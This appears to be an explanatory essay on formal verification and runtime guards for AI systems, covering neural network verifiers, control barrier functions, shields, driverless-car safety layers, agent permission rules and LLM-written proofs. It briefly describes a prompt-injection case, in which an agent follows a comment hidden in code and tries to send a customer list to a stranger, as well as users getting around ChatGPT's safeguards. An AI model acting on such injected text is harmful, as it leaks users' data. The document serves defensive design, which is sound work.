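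Suppose a robot's program adds the fact "safe(corridor)" to its model whenever the sonar detects nothing within a metre. This test would miss a child running towards the robot from further away, but a reader who sees the word "safe" may assume that the robot can't hurt anyone there and stop checking too early. If a programmer renamed the fact "p17", the robot would behave exactly as before, just as scrambled names make no difference to a classical planner.

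This objection applies to the names more than to the rules. A careful reader could still trace "p17" back to the sonar and find the one-metre threshold, which is much harder with a network's weights. Readable parts also help developers diagnose failures, as they did with TiPToP.

Reading a system's contents also has limits. A person who checked one of Cyc's 30 million assertions every minute for 2,000 hours a year would need 250 years, and would still not know what the assertions implied together. The STRIPS team could read every line of its action descriptions, but a stored plan still put one box in two places. Readability would have made AI easier to correct, but would not have been enough to make it safe. A symbolic system with the abilities of current agents would probably also have been too large for anyone to read.

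### A proof about a tiny network

Testing can't verify a network, because there are far too many inputs to try. Take a network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, which can each be anything from 0 to 1:

y = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

ReLU, a very common function in neural networks, leaves a positive number unchanged and replaces a negative one with 0. Suppose the specification is that y never exceeds 1.5.

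The quickest method follows the range of possible values through the network:

1. Both x₁ − x₂ and x₂ − x₁ lie between −1 and 1.
2. After ReLU, each lies between 0 and 1.
3. Their sum therefore lies between 0 and 2.

The result, y ≤ 2, is true but too loose to prove the specification. The method allows both terms to be 1 at once, which is impossible because when one difference is positive the other is negative. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) warns that methods of this kind can make "stupid mistakes due to severe overapproximations", though they work well in practice. These mistakes can prevent a proof but can't produce a false one, because they only make the range too wide.

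A verifier can get a tighter bound by splitting the problem into two cases. If x₁ is at least as large as x₂, the second term is 0 and y = x₁ − x₂. Otherwise the first term is 0 and y = x₂ − x₁. In both cases y ≤ 1, so the specification holds.

A verifier can split the problem into cases according to whether each ReLU is on or off. Each case is easy to check because the network becomes a linear formula once the verifier knows which ReLUs are on. But every split can double the number of cases, so k splits can produce 2^k cases. That is about a billion for 30 splits and about 2 × 10^90 for 300. Verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete in general, and no known method is fast on every instance of an NP-complete problem.

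### The aircraft networks

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, verified networks designed for a realistic task. The networks were built for ACAS Xu, a system that advises an unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid another aircraft. Its developers had stored the advice in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which raised concerns about memory on certified flight computers, so they explored replacing it with 45 networks that take up less than 3 megabytes in total. Each network has 300 ReLUs and takes in five numbers, such as the distance to the other aircraft and the speeds of the two aircraft. It scores five options: no turn, and a weak or strong turn to either side.

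Earlier certification work had included 1.5 million simulated encounters, which might reveal a fault but can't rule one out. Reluplex searches for an input that breaks the specification, and if it shows that none exists, the specification holds. It temporarily allows a ReLU's output not to match its input, repairs these mismatches one by one, and splits on a ReLU only after repairing it five times. The researchers often found that splitting on about a tenth of the ReLUs settled the rest.

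Reluplex proved for 41 of 45 networks that the score for "no turn" stays below a fixed threshold when the other aircraft is distant and much slower (the lowest score is the best). These proofs took more than two and a half hours each on average, and Reluplex ran out of time on the other four networks. It also proved that 42 networks never advise "no turn" in certain encounters with an aircraft directly ahead. When checking another property, it found an input on which a network disagreed with the original table, and the developers planned to retrain that network.

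Reluplex used ordinary computer arithmetic, which rounds numbers, because exact arithmetic would have been much slower. Katz and colleagues kept the rounding errors small but acknowledged that this did not fully guarantee the results.

### The 2026 competition

Verification has become much faster since then. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that three tools settled all 186 ACAS Xu problems within the limit of 116 seconds each. The overall winner, α,β-CROWN, needed about two seconds for many of them. It computes ranges on a graphics processor, using a more precise version of the method above, and splits the problem when the ranges are too loose.

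The table shows its results on some of the networks. The time limits marked "about" are averages.

| Network | Parameters | What the tool had to prove | Time limit | Proved | Disproved | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | Turning advice is correct in a given region | 116 s | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | Tiny changes to an image don't change its label | 100 s | 123 | 0 | 77 |
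| TinyImageNet classifier | 3.6 million | Same | 100 s | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | Same, for between one pixel and the whole image | about 20 min | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The largest network in the table was easier to verify than the smallest transformers, so the number of parameters is a poor guide to difficulty. Part of the difference is that the transformer problems had been filtered to remove easy ones. Transformers also multiply varying quantities together, so splitting on ReLUs isn't enough to reduce them to linear formulas.

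Whether a property can be proved also depends on the range of inputs it covers. The VGG16 proofs cover small changes to particular photographs, not every photograph of a cat. A robot controller with 10 million parameters would be almost 800 times as large as an ACAS Xu network but much smaller than VGG16. A tool might well prove that a slight error in one sensor reading hardly changes the controller's next command. To prove that the robot never falls, the tool would have to cover every posture the robot could reach and everything that could follow from it.

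The tools can be wrong. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, gave 94 answers that the organisers counted as incorrect, while α,β-CROWN gave one. ACT reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems, which may be a real advance. But it gave wrong answers on other networks, and few of the transformer problems could expose a false proof. Vibecheck, which two researchers built in two months with the coding agent Claude Code, came second overall and had no incorrect answers. The organisers want every tool to eventually output a proof that a separate program can check.

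### Language models

GPT-2, a language model from 2019, has 124 million parameters, slightly fewer than VGG16. In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) tried to verify that GPT-2's most likely next token (a word or part of a word) stays the same when the numbers that represent the prompt change slightly. They certified 49 of 50 prompts for the smallest changes and 20 for changes four times as large.

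Even those larger changes were only about 7% of what it would take to swap one token for its nearest alternative, so the certificates don't cover changing even one word of the prompt. They also depend partly on an error estimate from 20 random samples, which the researchers doubled for safety. When they multiplied it by 1.5 instead, an attack changed the next token in two certified cases. The certificates are good evidence that GPT-2 is stable against very small disturbances, but they are not proof.

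*BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) gives a more directly useful guarantee by proving upper and lower limits on the probability that a model's response to a given prompt will have some property. Its program explores the possible responses token by token and adds up their probabilities. Suppose it has found acceptable responses with a total probability of 0.70 and unacceptable ones with a total of 0.10. The remaining responses could be acceptable or unacceptable, so the probability of an acceptable response is between 0.70 and 0.90. Further exploration narrows the range. On three safety tasks, the method certified prompts as risky up to 7.6 times as often as a method based on random sampling did.

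Each of these proofs covers one prompt. A language-model agent keeps adding new material to its prompt, such as web pages and test results, and nobody can list in advance what those will contain.

### Controllers that run in a loop

The ACAS Xu properties describe the network's advice at one moment, so they don't establish that two aircraft will avoid colliding. A proof of that has to include the aircraft's motion, because each turn changes the network's next input. Engineers have two main ways to build such a proof.

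One way to prove that a learned agent is safe is to compute its reachable sets, the sets of states it could be in after each step. Suppose a drone has to hover at a fixed height. At every step its controller halves the error in height, and a gust can then move the drone by up to 0.1 metres. If the error starts anywhere between −1 and 1 metre, it is within 0.6 metres after one step, 0.4 after two and 0.3 after three. This bound keeps shrinking, so the drone will never hit a ceiling 1.5 metres above its target height.

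For a neural controller, the tool has to estimate each set, and it must err on the large side for the proof to be valid. The next step starts from the enlarged set, so the errors compound. If each step makes the set 10% too wide, after 50 steps it will be about 117 times its true width.

The other way is to find a Lyapunov function, which works like the energy of a ball rolling to the bottom of a bowl. The function V is zero at the target state and positive everywhere else, and it must fall at every step:

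V(next state) < V(current state)

Without gusts, V = (error)² works for the drone, because halving the error cuts V to a quarter. If V falls at every step throughout a region where V is below some level, the machine can never leave that region and will settle at the target. An engineer only has to prove that V falls over one step from any point in the region, and the proof then covers all later steps. To check a neural controller, a tool can combine the controller, a model of the machine and V into one large network, then verify that V always falls.

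Researchers still have to find V, and they now often train a second network to represent it. *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions* (2026) uses networks whose structure guarantees that they are positive away from the target, so there is less to verify. The paper leaves systems with more dimensions to future work.

Recent examples involve small systems and networks. In *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026), a solver proved that a neural controller would hold an iron ball at a set height, a problem with three state variables. The Lyapunov problems in the 2026 competition involved a simplified drone with six state variables and a network with only 275 parameters. Two tools settled all 80 problems, and no other tool proved any. A related set of problems, on certificates that a controlled machine will stay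 within safe limits, involved two to six state variables and networks with 1,000 to 4,000 parameters. By comparison, DeepMind's soccer robot has 20 joints, whose angles and speeds alone make up 40 state variables.

In *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks*, Wei and colleagues (2026) measured how quickly the problem grows. For a ring of connected units, they proved how much of the state space formed a safe region, meaning one the system would never leave once inside.

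| State variables | Neural controller | Standard engineered controller |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 86.88% | 60.45% |
| 4 | 30.47% | 22.40% |
| 6 | 6.06% | 4.31% |
| 8 | 0.85% | 0.55% |

The last row looks worse than it is, because a region that spans 55% of the range of each of eight variables fills only about 0.8% of the space. Measured as a share of each range, the neural controller's region still shrank from 93% to 55%, but the engineered controller's region shrank at about the same rate, so learning was not the main cause.

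Learning added to the problem of scale. A single proof that a planner is sound covers every model it is given, but a trained network needs a new proof whenever further training changes its weights. Each proof can also be harder for a larger network, even if the task is the same.

### Proofs about a model of the world

Even with unlimited computing power, a proof would not show that its model is correct. The competition's drone problems replace the real equations of a drone with a small network trained to approximate them, because the tools can handle the network's ReLUs more easily than the equations. A tool could prove that the controller is stable for this approximation, and a real drone might still crash.

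The gap is wider for controllers that rely on cameras. Another set of problems in the competition involved a controller that steers an aircraft along a taxiway using camera images. Nobody can write an equation for every image the camera might record, so the researchers used a second trained network to generate the images from four numbers. Two are the aircraft's position and heading, and the other two represent all other variation in the scene. The winning tool settled all 60 problems, but its proofs apply only to images that the generator can produce, which may not include, for example, images of a wet taxiway at sunset.

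A symbolic robot's model could also differ from the world. Shakey's model, for example, assumed that the robot could push BOX3. A learned model can fit the world better than a hand-written one, but it is harder to find its mistakes by reading it.

Engineers can narrow the gap by allowing for errors. The hovering proof holds for any sequence of gusts that move the drone by up to 0.1 metres, so the engineer doesn't need to predict the wind exactly. No proof about the model can show that 0.1 metres is enough, so someone still has to measure real gusts and decide.

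### Properties that nobody can write down

A proof can also establish the wrong property. In the 2017 study, one ACAS Xu specification was that "no turn" should never be the worst option if the other aircraft is distant and much slower. Reluplex found violations in 35 of 36 networks. The researchers later decided that this behaviour was acceptable, because the networks tend to repeat their previous advice, even when that advice was to turn. The specification was exact and seemed sensible, but it didn't match what people wanted.

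Turning the meaning of a sentence into mathematics is harder. One set of competition problems used small networks that classify sentences, for example to detect when a user asks whether a chatbot is a robot. For each sentence, the researchers generated rewordings, turned each one into a list of 30 numbers, and drew the smallest 30-dimensional box that contained all the lists. The tools had to prove that the network gave the right answer everywhere in the box. The winner proved this for 418 boxes and disproved it for 662. But a proof may not cover a rewording that nobody generated, because it may lie outside the box, and a disproof may rest on a point that doesn't correspond to any sentence.

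"Do no harm" is even harder to prove for a household robot, because engineers would need an exact test for harm that uses only things in their model of the home. They could limit the gripper's force near a person, but the robot could obey that limit and still hand a child a bottle of bleach. If they instead required that the robot's actions never make anyone worse off, they would have to define what would have happened without those actions and decide whether helping with a painful injection counts as harm. Many versions of the rule would also be satisfied by a robot that never moved, even when someone was choking and needed help.

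Engineers can train a network without writing an exact definition of good behaviour by having people rate examples of good and bad behaviour. The network may learn a useful approximation from those ratings, but a proof still needs the exact definition.

Symbolic agents also lacked a definition of safe behavior. If Shakey's goal was to move a box into another room, a plan that pushed the box into a person's leg would have been sound, because the planner had no facts about people. Its designers could ignore this because the robot only pushed blocks around a few rooms. The lack of a definition matters more now mainly because agents can do more, and a symbolic agent with the same abilities would need one just as much.

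## Can a verified component keep a learned agent safe?

Engineers who can't verify a large network can instead verify a small program placed between the network and the machine it controls. The method works well when the danger is easy to define and measure, as with the water level in a tank. It gives weaker protection in a car, because the program depends on estimates of how slippery the road is and what lies ahead. A language model wrote the largest recent proofs, which cover ordinary software and mathematics.

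### A shield for a water tank

A runtime shield blocks or replaces a policy's unsafe actions while the system runs. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) illustrate this in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* with a 100-litre hot-water tank that must never overflow or run dry. Water flows out at up to 1 litre a second and, when the inlet valve is open, flows in at 1 to 2 litres a second. To limit wear, the valve must stay in each position for at least three seconds. An RL policy controls the valve and is trained to save heating energy, although nobody knows exactly how energy use depends on the water level.

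The shield is built around a game:

1. The engineer writes the safety rules in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what must be true at every moment or at some later one.
2. The engineer also writes a rough model of the tank, with the flow rates but not the heater.
3. A program combines the two into a game, which for this tank has 602 states. At each step, an imaginary opponent picks any flows the model allows, and the controller picks a valve position. The program finds every state from which the controller can obey the rules for ever, whatever the opponent does.
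4. While the tank runs, the shield allows any action that is certain to lead to one of those states. If the policy picks a different action, the shield substitutes a safe one.

This shield never lets the policy open the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres. At 94, three seconds of inflow could add 6 litres and fill the tank. It also keeps the valve open until the tank holds 4 litres, because closing it at 3 could leave the tank empty three seconds later. The shield enforces both limits even if the policy hasn't learned them, so the engineer doesn't have to understand the policy.

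The shield can also run during training, so the policy never floods the tank while it learns. When the shield blocks an action, the training program can penalise the policy or give it the reward that the substitute action earned. Either way, the policy may still pick unsafe actions after training, so the shield has to stay on. According to *Follow the STARs* (2025), if engineers build the rules into the policy instead, they have to repeat that work whenever the rules, the reward or the surroundings change.

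The guarantee holds only if the tank behaves as the model allows. If a fault in the water main pushed in 3 litres a second, opening the valve at 93 litres could raise the level to 102. Alshiekh and colleagues' method counts any event outside the model as a win for the controller, so the proof would still be correct even if the tank overflowed.

### Barrier functions and backup controllers

The game needs a limited number of states, but a robot's position and speed vary continuously. For such machines, engineers often use a control barrier function, a formula h that is positive when the machine is safe and zero at the edge of safety. At each moment, a filter picks the command u that is closest to the policy's request and meets one condition:

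minimise (u − policy's command)²

while keeping (rate of change of h) ≥ −α × h

α sets how quickly the machine may approach the edge. Suppose a robot must stay half a metre from a wall, so h is its distance from the wall minus 0.5. Driving towards the wall at speed v reduces h at the rate v, so the condition becomes v ≤ α × h. If α is 1 per second, the robot may drive at 2 metres per second when it is 2.5 metres away, at 0.5 when it is 1 metre away, and not at all at half a metre. If the policy requests 1.5 metres per second, the filter changes nothing until the robot is within 2 metres of the wall.

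A Lyapunov function proves that a machine will settle at a target, whereas a barrier function proves only that it will not leave a safe region. The difficult part is finding a suitable h. A robot that follows the limit above at 2 metres per second has to slow down at 2 metres per second squared. If its brakes can manage only 1, the robot can't meet the filter's requirement. The engineer can fix this by subtracting the braking distance from h as well. Finding a formula that always leaves at least one workable command is much harder for a walking robot with dozens of joint angles and speeds.

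The Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed at Carnegie Mellon University in the 1990s, switches to a second controller instead of correcting the first:

1. The advanced controller, which may be a trained network, proposes a command.
2. A small decision program calculates where that command could take the machine before the next check.
3. If a simple, verified backup controller could still bring the machine to safety from all of those states, the program allows the command.
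4. Otherwise, the backup takes over while it can still recover. The advanced controller gets control back once the machine has enough room.

Simplex needs a backup that is safe to use at any time. A car can usually brake, but stopping in the fast lane of a motorway may cause a different crash, and a humanoid robot that freezes halfway through a step will fall over.

### A braking guard on a slippery road

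The simplest guard for a car uses full braking as its backup. It has to brake when the distance to an obstacle falls to

d = v × t + v² / (2 × a)

where v is the car's speed, t is the delay before the brakes act, and a is how quickly they slow the car. At 10 metres per second, with a delay of 0.1 seconds and braking of 5 metres per second squared, the car needs 1 + 10 = 11 metres. An engineer can prove that, under these assumptions, a guard that brakes at 11 metres always stops the car in time.

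On a slippery road, the same brakes might slow the car by only 2.5 metres per second squared. The car would then need 1 + 20 = 21 metres to stop, but the guard still brakes only when the obstacle is 11 metres away. The car hits the obstacle at about 7 metres per second, or 25 kilometres per hour. The proof is still valid, but it assumes a road with better grip.

The engineer could assume the worst grip and always brake at 21 metres. But on a dry city street, the car would keep stopping for things that an ordinary driver would pass safely, and the cars behind might hit it. The guard could instead use an estimate of the road's grip, but then the proof would depend on that estimate.

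The guard also needs the distance to the obstacle, which in most driverless cars comes partly from trained networks. If a network misses a pedestrian, even a verified guard will not brake.

### Guards in driverless cars

In 2017 Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems, published a broader set of driving rules called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety. One rule sets the gap to the car in front, based on the difference between the two cars' stopping distances. If both cars are driving at 10 metres per second, the rear car needs 11 metres to stop, as above. If the front car can brake at no more than 8 metres per second squared, it needs at least 6.25 metres to stop, so a gap of 4.75 metres is enough. The full rule also allows for the rear car accelerating before it reacts. But if the front car hits a lorry and stops dead, the rear car needs all 11 metres. The rules aim to ensure that a car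 does not cause a crash, but they cannot stop other drivers from running into it.

Other companies pair learned driving with separate checks. In December 2025, Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, described a system in which learned models generate the car's path and a separate onboard layer checks it. In January 2026, NVIDIA presented a system for the Mercedes-Benz CLA in which a conventional driving program runs beside a learned one as a guardrail. Neither arrangement proves that the car won't crash. Andrew Dickson notes in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that engineers use formal verification on the models inside driverless cars, but that no such car comes with a formal guarantee against crashing.

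A second system helps most when it fails for different reasons than the first. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gives the basic calculation. If two components each miss one hazard in 1,000, and their failures are independent, both will miss the same hazard only once in a million. But if the planner and the guard use the same camera, fog can make both fail at once, and the joint failure rate may be much closer to one in 1,000.

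Crash rates depend on the whole car, including its sensors, and on the roads it uses. A Waymo study compared 56.7 million driverless miles, up to January 2025, with a benchmark for human drivers in the same cities, and found 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries. This is good evidence that the cars were safer on those roads, but we can't tell from it how much the checking layer contributed, because there was no matching fleet without one. A company could investigate this by replaying recorded near misses in a simulator with the layer switched off, and by counting how often the layer brakes for no reason.

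Showing that a car rarely fails takes a great deal of driving. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that a car that drives a million miles without an intervention probably fails less than once per million miles. This slightly overstates the evidence, because a car that averages one failure per million miles still has a 37% chance of completing a million miles without one. To be 95% confident that the failure rate is lower than that, a company needs about three million miles without a failure. Fatal crashes are rarer. If human drivers have about one per 100 million miles, a company needs about 300 million miles without one to show with the same confidence that its cars do better.

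A driverless car's past record may also be a poor guide to its future safety. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that people might drive more aggressively around driverless cars once they get used to them. Each software update also changes the car, so miles driven with the old version are weaker evidence that the new one is safe.

### Permission rules for software agents

Guarding a software agent is easier in one respect, because the guard receives each tool call as exact text. In the online-shop example, the program around the model could let the agent read the project's files and run its tests, block all network connections, and require a person's approval for changes to the live database. If the model follows a comment hidden in the code and tries to send the customer list to a stranger, the program will still refuse the connection, because nothing the model reads can change the program's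 rules.

A fixed list is too crude for an agent that has to both read private files and send email. In 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich proposed CaMeL, a design for such agents. One language model receives only the user's request and writes a short program of tool calls. A second model reads emails and web pages but can't call any tools. An interpreter runs the program, tracks where every value came from, and checks the rules before each call. For example, a rule can stop the agent from sending a private file to an address that came from a stranger's email.

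These restrictions reduce the number of tasks an agent can complete. On AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking and travel tasks, CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks with its security guarantees, compared with 84% for an unprotected agent. One reason is that a model can't plan some requests, such as "do what this email asks", until it has read the email. The added security is probably worth this loss for an agent with access to a bank account.

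Permission rules don't ensure that an allowed action is a good one. An agent with permission to edit a shop's prices can still set the wrong price.

### Proofs that a language model writes

For some tasks, a program can check the finished work instead of each action. Lean is a programming language for writing computer-checkable proofs. A person can state a theorem in Lean and have a language model write the proof. Lean's kernel, a small proof checker, then accepts or rejects the proof. If it rejects the proof, the model tries again, much as in Kambhampati's proposal for plans. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that writing proofs is one of the best uses of language models because the checker will reject any invalid proof.

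The method now produces proofs too long for people to follow. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, used the company's model Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers that dates from 1859. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean. The mathematician Alex Kontorovich said that the computer is "way pickier than I am", but that he did not yet understand the proof (Associated Press, *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems*, 2026). Claude also rewrote the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem as 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days, which Anthropic had expected to take several years (TechRadar, *Anthropic 'formalizes' Fermat's Last Theorem like never before using Claude*).

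Lean itself has had bugs. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that programmers have written Lean's kernel in several languages, so people can check a proof with more than one version, and the same bug is unlikely to be in all of them. People can therefore rely on a proof that nobody has read, as long as they have read the theorem and agree that it is the right one to prove.

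### The proofs for 123 software libraries

Software can have the same kind of proof, but someone must first write the specification, as Metz points out in *Cyber Defence*. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the verification company Theorem that took its specifications from existing tests. Google's OSS-Fuzz project tests open-source software by feeding it huge numbers of generated inputs. Each test's entry point is a small program that passes the input to the library.

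Claude proved that, for 239 entry points in 123 libraries, no input under 64 megabytes would cause a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points*, 2026). The proofs run to 180 million lines (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026), and Rocq, a separate proof checker, checked them.

The work also uncovered bugs that tests had missed for years. One bug, in an image decoder, appeared only with an input of about 64 megabytes and more than 2 gigabytes of memory, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО*. Claude fixed the bugs it found and wrote new proofs for the fixed programs.

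The proofs cover the compiled instructions that the processor runs, so a compiler mistake can't undermine them. But they apply only to programs that do one thing at a time, on a RISC-V processor with a modelled version of Linux. Most phones and laptops use other processors, so they run different compiled code. The proofs also leave out any library code that the entry points don't reach.

Most importantly, they do not show that the libraries give correct answers. An image decoder that turned every photograph into a black rectangle could still pass. Programmers call such faults logic bugs, and often nobody has written down the rule that the program breaks.

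Anthropic tested how well Claude can find logic bugs, using 21 known examples. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) reports how many it rediscovered with two methods:

| Method | Claude had to infer the rule | Researchers supplied the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Code review by an agent | 11 | 20 |
| Informal proof of correctness | 8 | 21 |

Claude found nearly all the bugs once it had the rule, so much of the difficulty lay in working out what the program was supposed to do. Newer models are better at this. Without the rules, Claude Sonnet 4.5 found one bug by code review and Claude Mythos 5.2 found 15. Some of that gain may come from memory, because the newest models could recall most of the older bugs without seeing the code. The improvement was smaller but more convincing on the nine bugs that no model recalled, where the number found rose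 from zero to five.

Anthropic also found new bugs, including one in the Linux eBPF verifier, which decides whether small programs are safe to run inside the core of the operating system. That verifier is itself a guard, so the bug is a good reason to prove that guards are correct.

### Guaranteed Safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues want to extend this kind of assurance to AI systems that act in the world. Their proposal, Guaranteed Safe AI, has three parts:

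| Part | What it does | Example for a delivery drone |
|---|---|---|
| World model | Describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings | The drone's motion in gusts up to a stated strength |
| Safety specification | Defines which effects are acceptable | The chance of hitting a person is below one in a billion per flight |
| Verifier | Produces a guarantee that others can check | A proof that the controller meets that limit for every gust in the model |

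The world model has to include everything relevant to the specification, and should err on the pessimistic side. It must handle risks with known and unknown odds. The guarantee can be an absolute proof, an upper limit on the probability of harm, or an estimate of that limit that improves with more computation. Dalrymple and colleagues also want society to decide together which risks are acceptable.

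Advocates of proof argue that tests can't provide enough assurance for powerful systems. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users got around its safety measures within a day of its release. Advocates also compare AI to bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, but better theory later cut the failure rate to less than 0.4% per decade. The bridge example supports mathematical modeling more than proof, since Dickson points out that engineers' models estimate how likely a bridge is to fail and don't guarantee that it won't.

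### Dickson's objections and the replies

Dickson mainly objects that proofs apply to symbols, not to the physical world. Engineers used formal verification on the software of the Perseverance lander, which reached Mars in 2021. But about half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes only about 20% of the risk to software. On those figures, flawless software would have reduced the failure rate from about 50% to 40%.

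He also doubts that anyone can build the necessary world models. He argues that proving a DNA sequence harmless would require simulating its effects on a human body. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one unusually simple cell, while a body has about 36 trillion cells. Such a simulation would also need accurate starting data, and a map of about a millionth of a human brain takes up 1.4 petabytes.

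One reply is that Dickson's objection concerns a much harder task than the one proposed. Proving that a DNA synthesiser refuses to make certain known pathogens doesn't require a simulated body. That is a reasonable goal, because comparing a sequence with a list is a software problem. But the proof wouldn't cover pathogens missing from the list, and these may be the ones that a capable AI system makes more likely.

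Dickson accepted that AI would help with proofs, but he expected that only superintelligence would help much with models and specifications, and he thought that would be too late. Claude's long proofs support his first claim. The logic-bug tests are early evidence against the second, but only for software, where a model can read and run the code. Inferring what a decompression program should do is far easier than modelling a virus in a body.

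Dickson's last objection is that a buyer with a valid proof about a machine cannot easily check that the proof describes the machine in front of them, which may have a faulty part or a hidden back door. He concludes that such proofs would require continual physical inspections.

*Provably Safe AI*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, suggests a way around the difficulty of verifying networks. Researchers automatically extracted the method that a network had learned for addition, wrote it as a Python program, and proved that the program adds any two numbers correctly. The speaker calls this a toy example. Addition also has an exact definition, which most of a household robot's tasks lack. *Formal Verification is Overrated*, another FAR.AI talk, welcomes the use of AI to write verified software, but not as a substitute for work on AI safety.

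### The UK's Safeguarded AI programme

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is spending £59 million on Safeguarded AI, a programme that grew out of the same ideas. Dalrymple designed it and is now its technical adviser. When it began in 2024, it originally aimed to show that advanced AI could run important physical systems under mathematical guarantees, and to build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a verified "gatekeeper".

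ARIA has since changed the plan twice. First, it stopped choosing a team to train specialised AI for the programme and moved the £18 million for that work into tools for writing and checking proofs. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general models were improving so fast that he expected them to gain most of the necessary skills anyway. ARIA later dropped a planned call for projects on physical systems and made cybersecurity the programme's main focus. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, eight new projects now share £22 million to test whether AI can prove real software and hardware secure. Their goals range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices.

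In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's plan of May 2026, Nora Ammann says the programme changed direction because AI advanced faster than expected and international agreement on gatekeepers became less likely. She does not say that physical systems proved too hard to model, but the programme will now gather most of its evidence on software, where Dickson's objections are weakest.

Ammann's plan addresses some of his concerns. It includes research on how to show an outsider that a proof applies to a particular system, and on monitors that check whether the world still matches the model. In the braking example, such a monitor could detect during gentle braking that the car was slowing less than the model predicted, and increase the stopping distance the guard uses before an obstacle appeared. The programme ends in late 2027.
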